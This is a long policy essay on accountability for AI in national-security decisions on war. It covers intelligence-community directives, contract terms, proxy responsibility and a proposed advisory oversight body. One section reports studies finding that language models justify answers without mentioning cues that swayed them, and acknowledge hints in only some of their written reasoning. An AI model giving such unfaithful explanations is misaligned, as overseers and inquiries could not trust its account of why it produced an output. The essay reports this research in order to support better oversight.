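The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, requires analysts to add an endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source. The rule is in its directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which dates from January 2015 and does not mention AI. The directive defines a source broadly enough to include a machine's summary, but it also directs analysts to cite the most original source available. An analyst who relied on a model's summary of sixty reports could therefore follow the rule by citing the reports and not the model.

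The time limits are also poorly suited to decisions on war. Analysts must keep a copy of a source that may change or disappear, such as the transcript of a chat session, but often for only a year, or up to five years if the assessment has a stated time horizon. Both periods are shorter than the almost seven years between the British dossier on Iraq's weapons and the start of the Chilcot inquiry. In a crisis, American agencies may send out an assessment without its sources and supply them up to 30 days later, when a first strike could be long over.

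In late 2024, ODNI added a standard for open-source intelligence, which comes from public or commercially available material. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, the official in charge of this field, called it the first of several updates. According to Skopenow (2024), a company that sells tools for such research, the standard calls for analysts to acknowledge AI's contribution. The standard does not seem to cover a model that summarises secret intercepts.

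ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) went much further. It required agencies to enter every model in a shared registry, keep an inventory of restricted uses, and make their AI auditable. Agencies also had to tell recipients of data, for example through a watermark, when AI had produced or "substantially influenced" it. They had to give at least 30 days' notice of any expected change to their AI that could seriously harm another agency's work. If the developer in the threshold case had had a similar duty, the integrator might have learned of the more cautious scores.

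The directive has two gaps that can leave AI use hidden. Agencies can omit the label for security or operational reasons, or to protect sources, and most of the directive does not cover free public tools that staff use unmodified and on ordinary public terms. The directive would therefore not require an aide who lawfully summarised news reports with a free chatbot to tell the next reader that AI was used.

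"Substantially influenced" is also hard to apply. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports CIA plans for AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft and edit their judgements, but not do their thinking. A small edit, such as changing "may land" to "is likely to land", could change a minister's mind. The directive does not specify whether such an edit requires a label.

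### What remained in force in late 2026

The 2025 directive was based partly on a policy that is no longer in force. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, and a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework covered AI in national security systems and required agencies to catalogue and monitor high-impact uses. It also prohibited them from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that readers would recognise.

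On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The framework was NSM-25's companion, so it presumably no longer applies either. ODNI's directive takes its risk rules from the framework, but it also cites older laws and an executive order as its authority, and the new memorandum does not mention it. However, agencies must revise their policies to match the memorandum, so it is unclear whether the duty to label AI-influenced intelligence still exists.

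The president ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, within 90 days, which made it due by 3 September. The government does not appear to have published it, and a separate annex to the memorandum is classified. EPIC, a civil liberties group, titled its account of the change *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and requires testing, but it does not itself require anyone to tell readers that AI helped to write an assessment.

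Civilian agencies have firmer duties. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires them to list their AI uses, including doubtful cases. But it exempts AI in the intelligence agencies and AI that forms part of a national security system. A public inventory could therefore list an AI office assistant as a tool for shortening travel policies but omit its use on a threat assessment.

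According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs American agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. An investigator who searches only for "AI" could miss entries made after the order.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry and requires teams to assess the risks of their systems. But the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which drafts the main assessments for ministers, is in the Cabinet Office. A defence program's output could be used in one of its papers while the documents about the program's weaknesses stayed in the ministry. Civilian departments publish details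 of some of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but can withhold information on national security grounds.

The Australian government's policy on responsible AI, introduced in September 2024, requires most agencies to name an accountable official and publish a statement about their use of AI. It exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, which may adopt parts of it voluntarily. In her contribution to Erskine's submission, Sarah Logan cites a report by the inspector-general who oversees the intelligence agencies. The report found that many of these agencies had been active in organising AI governance boards and were aware of bias in training data.

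Logan wants more attention to whether the tools are accurate. She also calls for common rules on buying generative AI for use in decision-making chains, and opposes leaving the national security sector out of the government's wider discussions of AI safety. Common rules would help particularly when agencies use the same model, because a board inside one agency can list that agency's models but has no way of knowing that another agency is using one of them too.

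### What contracts can secure

A ministry cannot record information about an AI system that the vendor won't disclose. Ashley Deeks, also in the submission, recommends that defence contracts give the government good visibility into a system's training data, training process and limitations. This is partly for legal reasons, because a state that pleads a reasonable mistake will have to show that it understood what it had bought. According to Logan, the companies that collect data for language models have little commercial reason to cooperate with intelligence agencies, so the agencies struggle to check what they buy.

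Trump's memorandum partly addresses this problem by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The main concern was that a vendor might withdraw a tool in wartime, but such a clause could also prevent silent updates. Whether it does depends largely on who decides that a change is material. A vendor might regard an update that slightly lowers confidence scores as routine maintenance, even though in the threshold case it would hide more reports.

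Other American contract rules came from a dispute about political bias. In December 2025 the budget office ordered federal agencies to require certain documents from sellers of language models. These documents include user guides and acceptable use policies, and the order expires after two years unless the office extends it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. A company that resells another developer's model may also have to reveal the filters and hidden instructions it has added, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). This would help an investigator find out why two products based on the same model gave different warnings.

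The Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates for these rules on 20 October 2026. The budget office's order encourages agencies to apply the rules to national security systems but does not require it. It is unclear how the Pentagon's templates treat those systems.

None of this guarantees that an old version will still exist when investigators need to run it again. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the American standards agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they were concerned that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. They wanted evidence to be better preserved and contracts to have stronger terms on reporting incidents. A government could also require vendors by contract to deposit each version with a neutral third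 party for ten years. Smaller states may lack the bargaining power to get this term alone, but they might get it by buying together with allies.

### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

Experiments give good reason not to rely on a program's own explanation of why it predicted a landing. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern.

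Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can also leave out what influenced them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When the models had evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Later models may be more reliable, but an investigator would still have to establish how reliable the particular version was.

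An explanation requested months later is even weaker evidence. The ministry may have updated the model, and unless it saved the original session, the question will be the model's only input. The model will probably produce a sensible list of reasons to expect a landing, whether or not those reasons affected the output in March.

Erskine and Davis accept that organisations can document a model's outputs, but caution that nobody can audit particular points on the path to those outputs. The AI-use record works around this by preserving the model's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can change one input and see whether the warning changes. The record should also include any reasoning the model wrote at the time. If the model treated a rumour as confirmed in that text, investigators could tell which input to test.

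### The cost of admitting to AI use

Staff have a reason to leave records blank, because people think less of colleagues who use AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found this in four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. People who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to consider them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell their managers. Participants who read about workers using AI did rate them lower.

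*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced people's trust in professors, analysts, designers and others. Voluntary and compulsory disclosure had the same effect. Trust fell further if a third party exposed the use.

An official who considered only her reputation might still choose to hide her use of AI. Suppose trust in her would fall by 10 points if she disclosed it and by 25 if she hid it and was found out. She would then lose less trust on average by hiding it whenever the chance of being found out was below 40 per cent. If the ministry checked one assessment in ten, she would have little reason to disclose it.

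The participants in these studies were not intelligence analysts or ministers, and attitudes may change as AI becomes common in offices. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller loss of trust among people who liked technology and thought it accurate. A ministry could also make labelling less damaging to staff by having the software attach the label automatically, so that it no longer looks like an admission of wrongdoing.

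Some loss of trust is appropriate, because a minister should be wary of a summary nobody has checked. But a label might make her equally wary of everything. Altay and Gilardi (2024) labelled news headlines as AI-generated in experiments with nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. The label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, largely because readers assumed AI had written the whole headline without supervision. A label reading "AI translated the intercepts; two linguists checked them" would be less likely to mislead than one reading "contains AI".

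### Gaps in the records and some remedies

Uses of AI that nobody registered are the hardest to record. An aide may prefer the chatbot on his phone because the official one is slow or keeps a log. If he pastes in classified material, he also creates a security problem. ISOO (2026), the American office that oversees the handling of classified information, has issued a notice on using such information with AI tools. A ministry can block public chatbots on its own network, but an aide can still retype a paragraph at home. Providing an approved tool that works well would probably do more than blocking, as would letting staff declare a forgotten use later without punishment.

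Programs that claim to detect AI-written text are a poor substitute for labels and logs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 paragraphs contain undeclared AI text, and a detector finds 80 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900. It would flag 125 paragraphs, and 45 of those, more than a third, would be flagged wrongly. The ministry could use a flag as a reason to ask the writer for her notes, but not as proof that she used AI.

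A label at the top of an assessment does not carry over when someone copies one sentence into a brief. Watermarks hidden in the choice of words can survive copying but weaken as people rewrite the text. A ministry's document system could attach the record's number to each paragraph and keep it attached when someone copies the text. An official who retypes or paraphrases a sentence would have to add the number herself, as she would when citing a report.

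Readers can also stop noticing labels. California requires warnings for so many chemicals and places that residents routinely ignore the warnings. If every brief states that AI helped with spelling, the minister will skip the notice that AI produced the central judgement. The front page should mention only contributions that could change the decision, and leave translation and formatting to the full record. The minister's private office could also refuse to pass on a brief until someone has answered a question about the most important label, such as what the system left out.

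Spies who stole these records would learn from the inventory which models to try to corrupt, and from the logs what the government was worried about. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people from a central personnel agency. It would be safer to leave each log with the office that created it, under the same protection as the reports it describes, and to record who opens it.

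Some central matching is still necessary to discover a shared model. ODNI's directive allows separate registries for models too sensitive for the common one, so two agencies could each register the same model without knowing that the other had it. They could replace each model's name with a code calculated using a secret key and compare only the codes. Ordinary hashes would not be safe, because there are few enough models that a thief could hash every name and look for a match. If two codes matched, somebody with clearance for both programs would have to tell the minister that her two warnings might contain the same mistake.

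## Naming people to answer for the machine: proxy responsibility and an AI oversight body

Good records could show a minister that two warnings came from the same model, but only if someone is assigned to check them. They also don't settle who should answer for the model if it was wrong. Mitja Sienknecht proposes that designated people take responsibility for what a machine contributes to a decision on war, and that the state add an advisory body to make this possible.

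### What proxy responsibility means

Sienknecht uses "proxy" to mean a person who takes responsibility for a machine's decision because the machine cannot. Her definition also covers decisions by humans who cannot be responsible for them. A parent who answers for a window broken by a small child would be an example. This is almost the reverse of the usual meaning, in which a proxy acts for someone who remains responsible. When a shareholder authorises a proxy to vote at a meeting, for instance, the vote counts as the shareholder's own.

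A parent answers for a child because of the parental role, and may have done nothing wrong. In a ministry, the role would be a post whose written duties include answering for a particular program. To be fair to the official in that post, the ministry should ask her to accept this duty before the program goes into use, while she can still refuse or demand more tests.

If the head of analysis takes responsibility for the sorting program in the threshold case, she answers for which reports it hides, but not for everything that follows from its output. The prime minister still answers for the strike. The head of analysis would owe an explanation first to her minister, who answers to parliament. After a mistaken war, she would also owe one to an inquiry and to the victims.

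Sienknecht (2024) looks for such people in the political, military and economic systems around the machine, each of which adds a layer of responsibility. In the island case, an executive at the company that sells the model might answer for the accuracy of its test results, an officer for how the ministry set up the model, and a minister for allowing its output to reach the cabinet.

She argues that more of these relations are needed as machines become more autonomous. A program that translates intercepted messages may need only one person to answer for it. If an underwater vehicle can sink a ship without human approval, somebody has to answer for its firing rules, its tests, the waters it patrols and the decision to leave it switched on during a crisis. Adding people could make it harder to tell who is responsible, so each of these duties should belong to one named person.

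### How it differs from vicarious liability, command responsibility and scapegoating

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay if its delivery driver negligently injures a cyclist while working, however well it trained the driver. This liability normally requires a wrong by the employee, and a program cannot commit one. An insurer can also settle the claim without anybody explaining what happened. Proxy responsibility requires no wrongdoer, and it falls on a person who knew beforehand that they would bear it.

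Command responsibility, the doctrine that Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt to AI targeting, requires personal fault. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty only if she knew or should have known about her forces' crimes and failed to take reasonable measures against them. Proxy responsibility could apply even where nobody committed a crime or was careless. It therefore covers cases that command responsibility misses, but it may be unfair to the person who holds it.

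Naming a proxy in advance does not remove the danger of scapegoating, in which others choose someone to blame after the harm, often because he is too weak to object. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, describes a radiologist who knows in advance that her signature makes her legally liable for a machine's reading of a scan, although she has not done the thinking that the signature should represent. The post calls her a "human-as-shield". A proxy is only a shield without enough time and information to check the machine and the authority to refuse its output.

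British banking already has a similar system. After the 2008 financial crisis, senior bankers could often avoid penalties by saying that a committee had decided or that nobody had told them. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager, but only if the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

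The bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank properly checked its supplier's assurances that it was ready. Abarca did not write the software, and he may not have been able to predict how it would fail, but the regulator could identify what he should have done. An official who accepted a vendor's test results for a warning program without checking them would be in much the same position.

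### What the oversight body would do

Governments have accepted in general that people should answer for military AI. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, NATO's principles require that "clear human responsibility shall apply". But this does not specify who should be responsible, or how that person could know enough to be fairly held responsible.

Sienknecht's oversight body addresses the second problem. She argues that it would create the preconditions for attributing proxy responsibility to individuals, so the body would not take on that responsibility itself. Erskine and Miller describe it as advisory, which leaves the decision on war with the political leader. They also credit Sienknecht with the point that decision-support systems attract less public debate than autonomous weapons and less scrutiny during development, which helps explain why such a body might be necessary.

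A government that adopted the idea would have many details to settle. The island state, for example, could place the body beside the prime minister's office, so that no agency controlled the people reviewing its software. It might have five members:

- a chair who can reach the prime minister at any hour;
- an AI engineer who can test the models;
- a military officer who knows how a fleet prepares to sail;
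- a lawyer who knows what evidence a claim of self-defence requires;
- a procurement specialist who can get information from the companies that supply the models.

Together, the oversight body's members would connect the political, military, legal and economic systems. For example, the procurement specialist might hear that a vendor is about to release a more cautious version of its model. The engineer could work out that more reports would then fall below the 0.7 threshold, and the officer could say which kinds of reports the analysts would miss.

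The body would do most of its work before any crisis. An office that wanted to use a program would have to name a person to answer for it. The body would check that this person had seen the test results and could switch the program off, and the person would then accept the duty in writing. If nobody would accept it, the body would advise against using the program. A refusal would be informative, since it would probably come from someone who knew the program well.

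Once the program was in use, the oversight body would receive its AI-use records, notice of every new version and a list of its false alarms. The body's members would need clearance to read both what the program had displayed and what it had left out.

In a crisis, the body would give the prime minister a page setting out what AI had contributed to the advice she had received and how far she could rely on it. It would not advise her on whether a war was justified. She would reply in writing, giving reasons if she rejected the advice.

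With these steps in place, the head of analysis could no longer say that nobody had put her in charge of the filter, and the prime minister could no longer say that she had never heard of it. An inquiry could then fairly identify which of them, if either, was at fault, and it would know who had promised to answer for the filter even if neither was.

### A crisis from first warning to decision

Suppose the island state has had this body for a year, and the state's warning program rates a landing within 48 hours as likely. An intelligence agency sends a similar warning twenty minutes later.

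| Time | What happens | Who answers, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The defence ministry's program issues its warning | The director of warning, who accepted responsibility for the program's output |
| 02:30 | The agency's warning arrives. The duty officer forwards both and calls the oversight body | The agency's own named official, for its program; the duty officer, for passing on both warnings with their labels |
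| 03:30 | The body's engineer finds that the same model produced both warnings from the same reports | The engineer, for making this check |
| 05:00 | An analyst reads twenty of the reports that the filter hid. Several mention fuel shortages | The integrator and the head of analysis, for the filter; the body's officer, for having the hidden reports read |
| 05:30 | A planning program estimates low casualties for a strike, on the assumption that the rival will withdraw after losing two ships | The head of plans, who accepted responsibility for this program |
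| 06:30 | The chair gives the prime minister a one-page note on all of this | The chair, for the note's accuracy and for making sure she reads it |
| 07:00 | The defence minister urges a strike. The prime minister sends her ships to sea and orders a reconnaissance flight | The defence minister, for his advice; the prime minister, for the decision |
| 11:00 | The flight finds no fuel tankers in the rival's port. The prime minister decides against a strike | The prime minister |

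The note matters because it changes the estimated probability of an attack. Suppose the figures are the same as in the earlier calculation. The prime minister's staff first treat the two warnings as independent and tell her the probability is 64 per cent. The engineer's discovery lowers this to 31 per cent, or odds of 4 to 9. If reports of fuel shortages are half as likely before a real landing as when no landing is coming, the odds fall to 2 to 9, about 18 per cent. If an absence of tankers is also a quarter as likely before a real landing, the odds fall further to 1 to 18, about 5 per cent.

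If the prime minister had ordered the strike at 07:00 despite the note, she would have been responsible for ignoring it, and the oversight body would have done its job. If the engineer had forgotten to compare the models and she had ordered the strike based on the 64 per cent figure, he would have been responsible for that omission. She would have had a good excuse for relying on the wrong figure, but she would still have had to justify using force at all.

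The hardest case is when everyone is careful. Suppose the engineer finds two unrelated models, the hidden reports support the warning, and cloud prevents the flight from seeing the port. The prime minister orders a strike at the last possible moment. It kills 200 sailors, and no landing was coming, but no one deserves blame for the deaths.

The director of warning would then have to keep her promise by explaining in public how the program went wrong, answering the families' questions and taking the program out of use. She would not deserve punishment. The lorry driver in Maximilian Kiener's example owes the child's parents an explanation without having signed anything, but the director's signature settles in advance who has to answer and gives her a claim to the records she needs to answer well.

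### Advising without a veto

In January 2003 Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's senior legal adviser, told the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, that invading Iraq without the Security Council's authority would be unlawful. Straw replied, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it." Wood could not stop the war, but he was responsible for giving Straw sound advice, and Straw was responsible for rejecting it. Because both men wrote their views down, the Iraq Inquiry could tell the two responsibilities apart.

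A member of the oversight body could be responsible for a note to the prime minister in the same way. The director of warning has promised more than Wood did, because she answers for a machine's output. If she cannot stop that output from reaching the cabinet, she is responsible for something she cannot control, and the argument for a responsibility gap began with people in that position.

She therefore needs the power to withdraw the program, or at least to mark its output as unfit to support a decision on force, even though she has no power over the war itself. The oversight body could have the same power as a backstop, although this would go beyond the advisory role that Sienknecht proposes. Technology companies have tried both advisory and binding oversight. Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee, Aether, advises the company's leaders, while Meta's Oversight Board can order the company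 to restore or remove a post.

A veto over the war itself would be much harder to defend. Five unelected experts could prevent a state from resisting an invasion because they objected to its software, even if the government had other evidence that the invasion was real.

An advisory body could also make it easier for a leader to avoid responsibility. Filler draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that leaders may sometimes have to use violence to prevent a greater evil but remain responsible for the wrong they do. Filler wants this responsibility to stay entirely with the people who decide when and how to use force. A prime minister could shift it onto independent experts by announcing that they had approved the warning. The body can make this harder by choosing its words carefully. It could write that a program raised two false alarms in forty tests, and never that a warning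 "justifies action".

### Whether another committee makes things worse

The body adds five people to a decision that already involves too many people to sort out who is responsible. If the members vote and publish only the result, each can hide behind the majority, and an inquiry may learn only that "the body advised" the prime minister. That would work against Sienknecht's aim of holding individuals responsible. Each member could instead sign the part of the note that he or she had checked, and anyone who disagreed could attach a dissent.

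Other people may also check less because the body exists. In the earlier example, one false warning in eight got past three people who each had an even chance of noticing it. Suppose the oversight body catches 80 per cent of false warnings. If the other three keep checking, only one false warning in 40 reaches the prime minister. But if they stop because they think checking is now the body's job, one in five gets through, which is worse than before the body existed. A government could test for this by planting errors in exercises and recording who notices them first.

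### Whether the body could work in time

In the invented crisis, the oversight body had more than four hours before the cabinet met. It could use that time because a member was on call, the records were ready and an analyst already had clearance to read the hidden reports. A committee that first had to assemble and ask for access would have been too late for the meeting.

Even a few minutes can be enough for a narrow, rehearsed check. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that the stations had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes. The officers knew whom to ask, and the stations did not depend on the computer that had produced the false warning.

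No committee could hold a discussion in the time an automated system allows, or in the ten minutes a nuclear warning might leave a leader, so the body could give useful advice only in advance. For example, it could advise the government never to launch on one system's warning alone, and specify which separate sensors the duty officer must consult. If the government could not meet that condition, the body could recommend against deploying the system.

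### Who would keep the body independent

A prime minister who wanted a war would benefit from having allies on the oversight body. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* sets out conditions for a body that supervises a company. The company must not be able to take back the body's funding or penalise members for decisions it dislikes, and the body should control its own membership. The body should also apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law, which Meta's board uses.

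The conditions on money and standards suit a government fairly well. Parliament could fix the body's budget for several years, and the body could publish its criteria for a reliable warning program before a crisis, so that nobody could relax them during one. Letting the body control its own membership is more troublesome, because a secret body that chose its own members and advised on war would be independent of the voters as well as of the prime minister. Fixed terms and appointments approved by parliament would be a better compromise. The article also recommends members from different parts of the world, which is hardly possible if they must read a state's secret intelligence.

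Written rules may not be enough to protect an oversight body. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programs, leaving it without a quorum. A government can also weaken an oversight body quietly, by delaying a new member's security clearance or declaring that a program is outside the body's remit. Members cannot investigate a program if nobody tells them it exists, so they would need the right to search an agency's software inventory themselves.

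The economic system raises its own problem of independence, because the people who best understand a commercial model may have worked for its vendor or hope to. If the oversight body excluded them all, it could lack expertise. It could instead let them explain how a model works but bar them from judging whether the state should rely on it.

### Whether it is fair to blame someone for an unpredictable output

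Medicine faces a similar question when doctors use AI that nobody can fully explain. Nyholm, Lang and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose that the people involved take on some responsibility for errors even though they are not strictly to blame, and argue that this would make it permissible for hospitals to use such systems.

Agreeing to answer for an error does not make an innocent person guilty of carelessly causing it, but it does create a new duty, as a promise does. If the director of warning has promised to explain the program's mistakes and then refuses to meet an inquiry, she can deserve blame for the refusal.

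The agreement must also be voluntary, which it hardly is when a junior officer accepts the duty because his commander tells him to. The post should go to someone senior enough to refuse it without harming her career. Even her consent has limits when the dead are citizens of another country, because agreeing to answer to them does not entitle her to decide on their behalf that exposing them to the risk was acceptable.

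Mainz, Munch and Bjerring raise a deeper objection. They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person, which gives us some reason to welcome responsibility gaps and to prefer automated decisions, especially where the risk of wrongdoing is high. On this view, naming a proxy imposes a burden that no one would otherwise bear. They claim only a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. Other reasons probably do outweigh it in decisions on war. Leaders who expected to bear no guilt might start wars more readily, and the harm to the people they attacked would be far greater than the burden the leaders avoided.

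Their argument is still a good reason to treat careful proxies mildly. Suppose a well-tested program has a 5 per cent chance each year of producing a serious false warning that no reasonable check would catch. Over a four-year term, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. If the ministry dismissed the proxy whenever this happened, it would ruin the careers of almost one in five careful officials. The others would learn to suppress any warning that might turn out to be false, including some that were true.

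The banking rule avoids this by penalising managers only for failing to take reasonable steps. For AI in decisions on war, a proxy could always be required to explain what happened, lose her post if she neglected her checks, and face disciplinary or criminal proceedings if she hid what she knew. Some terrible mistakes would then go unpunished. Victims may find that hard to accept, but punishing a careful official would not punish whoever wronged them.

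### Osoba's governance standard

A ministry may have hundreds of people using AI every day, and an oversight body can examine only a few of their programs. Osoba proposes a minimal standard for governing AI throughout a military organisation, adapted from practice in private companies. He argues that adopting it can foster a culture of accountability, which would combine technical knowledge with the trained judgement people need when they disagree about what good governance requires.

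NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is one example of private-sector practice that could be adapted in this way. It is voluntary for companies and divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. For the sorting program, governing would mean putting someone in charge of it, mapping would mean finding out which decisions its output could affect, and measuring would mean counting what the filter hides. Managing might mean lowering the threshold or withdrawing the program. A ministry that did all this would probably have found the one-sided filter during routine work.

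Such a standard also covers people whom an oversight body would never meet, such as the aide who uses an AI office assistant. But an organisation can fill in every form without anyone expecting to answer for the result. Under Sienknecht's proposal, a named person would have to answer for it. The standard would help an inquiry decide whether that person had been careful, because it would set out the reasonable steps expected of someone in her post.

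Erskine and Miller quote Osoba's view that international stability requires responsible states to subject their national security operations, including decisions to go to war, to international norms. An obvious danger with an oversight body is that a slow review could weaken deterrence. Suppose the rival needs 18 hours to put enough troops on the island to hold it, and the defending ships need 10 hours to get there. If the ships wait in port for a six-hour review, they arrive after 16 hours, in time to prevent the landing. If the review takes 12 hours, they arrive four hours too late, and a rival who knew this would have a reason to attempt the landing.

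The ships could also leave while the review continues. They would then arrive after 10 hours and receive its result two hours later, with six hours to spare. So the delay depends largely on which actions have to wait for the review. A government could let its forces disperse, sail and keep watch immediately, and require the review only before they open fire. It would still need an exception for ships that come under attack on the way.

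Careful procedures might even strengthen deterrence in some crises. A rival who fears that faulty software will trigger a first strike has a reason to strike before it does. If he believes the other side checks its warnings, he has less reason to hurry. But he would be hard to convince, since he cannot inspect the checks and may suspect the other side of exaggerating them.

### Doing without a new body

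*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) proposes leaving responsibility with officials instead of using proxies or a special committee. It argues that an AI system in a bureaucracy is part of the institution's structure, rather than a mere tool or a moral subject, and that in a carefully designed system the AI supports officials' moral agency without taking any of it away. The paper considers this arrangement democratic as long as all the officials answer to elected politicians.

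On this account, the sorting program is like a rule requiring a registry clerk to lock certain letters in a cabinet. The rule makes no decisions, so nobody has to answer on its behalf, and the people who wrote it and kept it in force answer for their own conduct. This account is simpler than proxy responsibility, and it fits the threshold case well because the integrator and the head of analysis chose what the program would hide.

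Proxy responsibility works less well when a carefully tested program fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, since every official may have acted properly. It also assumes that officials know which programs have become part of the structure. A ministry might manage without an oversight body if it already had a complete inventory, well-trained staff and a minister who asked questions. But if an aide can put a machine-written sentence into a threat assessment unnoticed, somebody would first have to find out how the structure had changed.

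## How legislatures, inspectors and other states could find out

An oversight body beside the prime minister's office could tell her which warnings came from AI, but Parliament, the courts and foreign governments would still know little more than she chose to tell them. They have ways to get facts out of an unwilling government, but these methods work less well when secret institutions rely on opaque software.

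### A black box inside a black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, who worked as a lawyer at the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, describes two black boxes. The outer one is official secrecy, which hides a government's intelligence and technology from its own public as well as from adversaries. The inner one is the opaque AI systems that officials use. In a podcast of the same name (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she points out that secrecy also keeps information from officials. A government lawyer with clearance for a case about nuclear secrets may know nothing about a counterterrorism operation.

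Secrecy has left a legislature misinformed about war before. In August 1964 Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in Vietnam after the White House reported that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. The attack had not taken place. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book, argues that Congress would probably not have given Johnson such broad authority if more people had known the truth. A historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, later found that its staff had passed on the intercepts that pointed to an attack and left out most of those that did not. The agency declassified his study in 2005. The sorting program in the threshold case made a similar selection, but people made the one in 1964, and a historian was able to find what they had left out.

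AI makes it harder to judge whether a secret operation is lawful, because it moves some legal choices from lawyers to engineers. Deeks describes an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent and a third a detailed specification. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same drivers, partly because someone had to decide whether three seconds of speeding counted. An engineer who programs a system to recognise an "imminent attack" has far more to decide, and a legislator who sees only the resulting warning won't know what the engineer decided.

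Blame also becomes harder to assign. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried out a particular drone strike. If software contributed to a mistake, they must also work out whether its developers or its users were at fault. Deeks calls this combination "double unaccountability".

The excerpt adds that AI may weaken two informal checks: leaks and tensions between agencies. Rival agencies normally have a reason to challenge each other's weak evidence. If they rely on the same model, they may agree on a false warning, and their agreement may reassure legislators.

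### A law modelled on covert action

American law requires the president to approve each covert action in a written finding, and generally to share it with members of Congress before the action begins. Deeks (2023) proposed a similar process for high-risk AI in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* In a signed "AI Determination", the president would describe the tool, name the agencies that may use it and conclude that it is necessary, lawful and worth the risk. Certain congressional committees would learn of the determination soon afterwards, and of significant failures and changes later.

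*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) summarises the book's other proposals, which include a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, an independent expert board with access to secrets, and a joint committee of Congress on AI. In her Just Security article *The Double Black Box*, Deeks says the committee should have permanent staff. She also calls for "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI, including how it trains people to avoid automation bias. Patel, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, doubts that secretive agencies would publish more than boilerplate.

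A signed determination would stop a president from claiming never to have heard of a tool. But the 2023 proposal focuses on systems that could start a conflict or use force autonomously, that lead directly to someone's detention or prosecution, or that could cause dangerous tensions if an adversary discovered them. It would cover the armed underwater vehicles in Deeks's imagined accidents. The sorting program only chooses what an analyst reads, so the ministry could argue that it needed no determination, and nobody would think to request one for an office assistant. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter oversight of AI that contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force. Its criteria come closer to covering the threshold case, although they were written with weapons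 and targeting in mind.

Another difficulty, according to Patel, is that notification rules are designed for separate actions that somebody can report, whereas a decision-support system may run day and night. Congress would have to specify which of the system's outputs it wanted to hear about. This is easier for decisions on war than for most uses of AI, because the decision to use force is a separate action even if the software runs continuously. Congress could require every report of a new use of force to name the AI systems that contributed to the assessments behind it. Officials would then have to look for AI office assistants as well as registered programs.

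### What legislators may ask and repeat

Congress has stronger powers than the British or Australian parliament. Its committees can subpoena documents, question officials and cut off a program's money. Deeks thinks regular questions could influence which systems officials buy, because officials who expect to explain a system's recommendation have a reason to choose one that offers some explanation. But both parties see AI as vital to competition with China, so members may not want to restrain a program even after serious mistakes.

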